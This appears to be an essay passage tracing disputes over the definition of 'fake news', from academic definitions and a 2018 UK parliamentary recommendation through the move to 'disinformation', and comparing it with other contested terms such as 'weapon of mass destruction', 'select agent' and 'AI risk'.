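After the American election of 2016, researchers tried to give "fake news" an exact meaning. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, for example, used it for news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers. This definition includes an invented report that the Pope had endorsed a candidate, but not an honest mistake in a newspaper. Donald Trump instead used the phrase to dismiss a whole broadcaster. Habgood-Coote's *The term ‘fake news’ is doing great harm* describes a press conference at which Trump refused a reporter's question with the words "CNN is fake news", without saying which of CNN's stories was false.

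In July 2018, Britain's parliamentary committee for culture and media recommended that the government stop using the phrase "fake news" and use agreed definitions of "misinformation" and "disinformation" instead. According to a summary of the committee's report by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2018), people were using "fake news" for fabricated stories, misleading headlines, satire, and anything they disliked.

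The government's reply appeared that October. Johnstone's *Government bans use of phrase ‘fake news’* (2018) reported steps to keep the phrase out of official documents, but the headline overstates the reply. Wiggin's *Government publishes response to Select Committee’s interim report* says that the government agreed the term was poorly defined and had "sought to move away" from it. That describes a preference about vocabulary, with no penalty for using the phrase. Even the reply was published under the title *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2018), which kept the rejected phrase in inverted commas, the name by which readers knew the subject.

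### Whether to abandon the phrase

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote reached a similar conclusion at almost the same time in *Stop talking about fake news!* (2018), which gave three reasons why academics and journalists should abandon the phrase. First, it has no stable public meaning, so either it is nonsense, its meaning changes with context, or its meaning is contested. Second, it is unnecessary because we already have plenty of words for how people come to believe falsehoods. Third, politicians use it as propaganda, and anyone else who uses it makes that propaganda more respectable.

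Habgood-Coote wanted less new vocabulary than the committee did. In an essay for general readers, he suggested that "lie", "bullshit" and "unreliable" would be enough in most cases. Hearing "CNN is unreliable" at least prompts people to ask what it got wrong.

Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019), in *Why we should keep talking about fake news*, replied that these reasons did not justify giving up the phrase. They had elsewhere defined fake news as widely spread stories that people pass on as the product of standard journalism when they are not. This definition covers cases that the word "lie" does not, such as when someone sincerely forwards an invented story that fools people by looking like journalism. It also gives critics an answer to Trump, because a broadcaster that checks its sources is not fake news even if he dislikes its coverage.

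Habgood-Coote's first reason, taken alone, would also require people to abandon "democracy" and many other useful words with disputed meanings. His third reason is harder to dismiss. A writer who carefully defines "fake news" still helps to keep the phrase in circulation, and a politician who uses it against a reporter will not have read the definition. But if scholars stop using the phrase, the public will hear only the politician's meaning. Whether scholars do more damage by using the phrase or by abandoning it is a factual question, and neither side measures this in its arguments. In *Fake news, conceptual engineering, and linguistic resistance*, Habgood-Coote (2022) later replied to Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken, and to Étienne Brown, who had also defended the phrase.

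### The quarrel moves to "disinformation"

The British government defined disinformation as false or manipulated information that people deliberately create and share to deceive, either to do harm or for political, personal or financial gain, and misinformation as false information that people share inadvertently. The distinction is useful but depends on what the person sharing the information knows and intends. If a man invents and shares a story that a polling station has closed, and his aunt believes it and forwards it, the story is disinformation when he shares it but misinformation when she does. An official who finds it online may be unable to tell which it is.

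Intel Today's *Fake News & Disinformation* (2018), a blog post from four days after the government's reply, called the new definition "highly dubious" and preferred an older one that mentions only false information and intent to deceive. One blog post is weak evidence, but larger disputes followed. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, suspended it within weeks after critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, and closed it that August. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, which had been accused of monitoring lawful criticism, became the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. In January 2025 a presidential order accused the previous American administration of infringing free speech under the guise of combating misinformation and disinformation.

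Replacing "fake news" with "disinformation" only partly relabelled the same quarrel. Politicians used "fake news" to accuse journalists of inventing stories, whereas in the quarrel over "disinformation", campaigners and politicians accused officials of suppressing them. Both quarrels were about who may declare a story false and what should happen to it afterwards, which a change of vocabulary could not settle. The new vocabulary did bring some benefit. A civil servant can write "disinformation" to tell colleagues that she means deliberate deceit, which was never clear from "fake news". Politicians kept using the old phrase because nobody could stop them.

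### Famous terms and quiet ones

| | Gain-of-function research | Weapon of mass destruction | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a narrow meaning | US funding agencies | A UN commission | Scholars |
| What that meaning controlled | Federal grants | The commission's remit | Their own papers |
| Who departed from it | The public, then the White House | Congress, then the White House | Politicians |
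| Later change | Wider official definition, old phrase restored | Ordinary bombs, then a drug | New official terms, also disputed |

Only the history of "fake news" comes close to the usual worry about narrow definitions, that careless speakers will weaken them, and its definitions were not binding outside the articles that contained them. Legislators and presidents made the largest changes to the other two terms. They read the earlier definitions, or could have, and wrote wider ones for their own purposes. NIH officials applied the narrow rules of 2014 and 2017 to real grants while senators and journalists argued in other terms. When the White House changed the rules, those officials applied the new ones just as promptly.

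We cannot tell from these cases how often definitions fail, because the terms are famous partly for the quarrels over them. Definitions that people follow without much public dispute get less attention. The Congressional Research Service describes one from the same field. A 2002 law required the government to list "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and officials must review the list at least every two years. In 2023 the programme had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people, all of whom needed to know what was on the list. The list must have caused disagreements among specialists, but few people outside laboratories have heard the term.

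"Select agent" had advantages that "AI risk" lacks. It was an artificial phrase with no popular meaning to displace, it referred to a list that anyone could check, and politicians gained nothing by using it. "AI risk" consists of ordinary words and attracts money and alarm, so the three famous terms may be a fair guide to its prospects, though they are a poor guide to definitions in general. Researchers who wanted to learn how often narrow definitions hold would have to choose terms without knowing their histories. They could, for instance, draw fifty risk terms at random from the definitions sections of laws passed in the 1990s and trace how legislators, courts and newspapers have used each one since.
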